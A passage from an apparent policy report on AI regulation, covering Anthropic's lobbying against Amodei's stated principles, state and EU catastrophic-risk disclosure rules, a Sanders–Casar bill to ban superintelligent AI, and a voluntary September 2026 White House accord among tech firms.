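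Anthropic's lobbying has so far not matched Amodei's essays. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI wrote on X that the company had used its influence to support only one federal bill, which Common Dreams describes as an industry draft from October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Thezvi found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a competing bill. Amodei has since said that passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's response to the next serious bill will be a fairly direct test of whether its lobbying matches his position.

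California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate compliance document, so its rule about delaying while it has a lead stays voluntary. Calvin complains that the compliance document has no binding provisions on internal use. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would go much further, permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

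The White House chose a much milder approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord is voluntary. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. If an auditor found a danger and advised a company to stop training, ignoring that advice could embarrass the company but would break no law.
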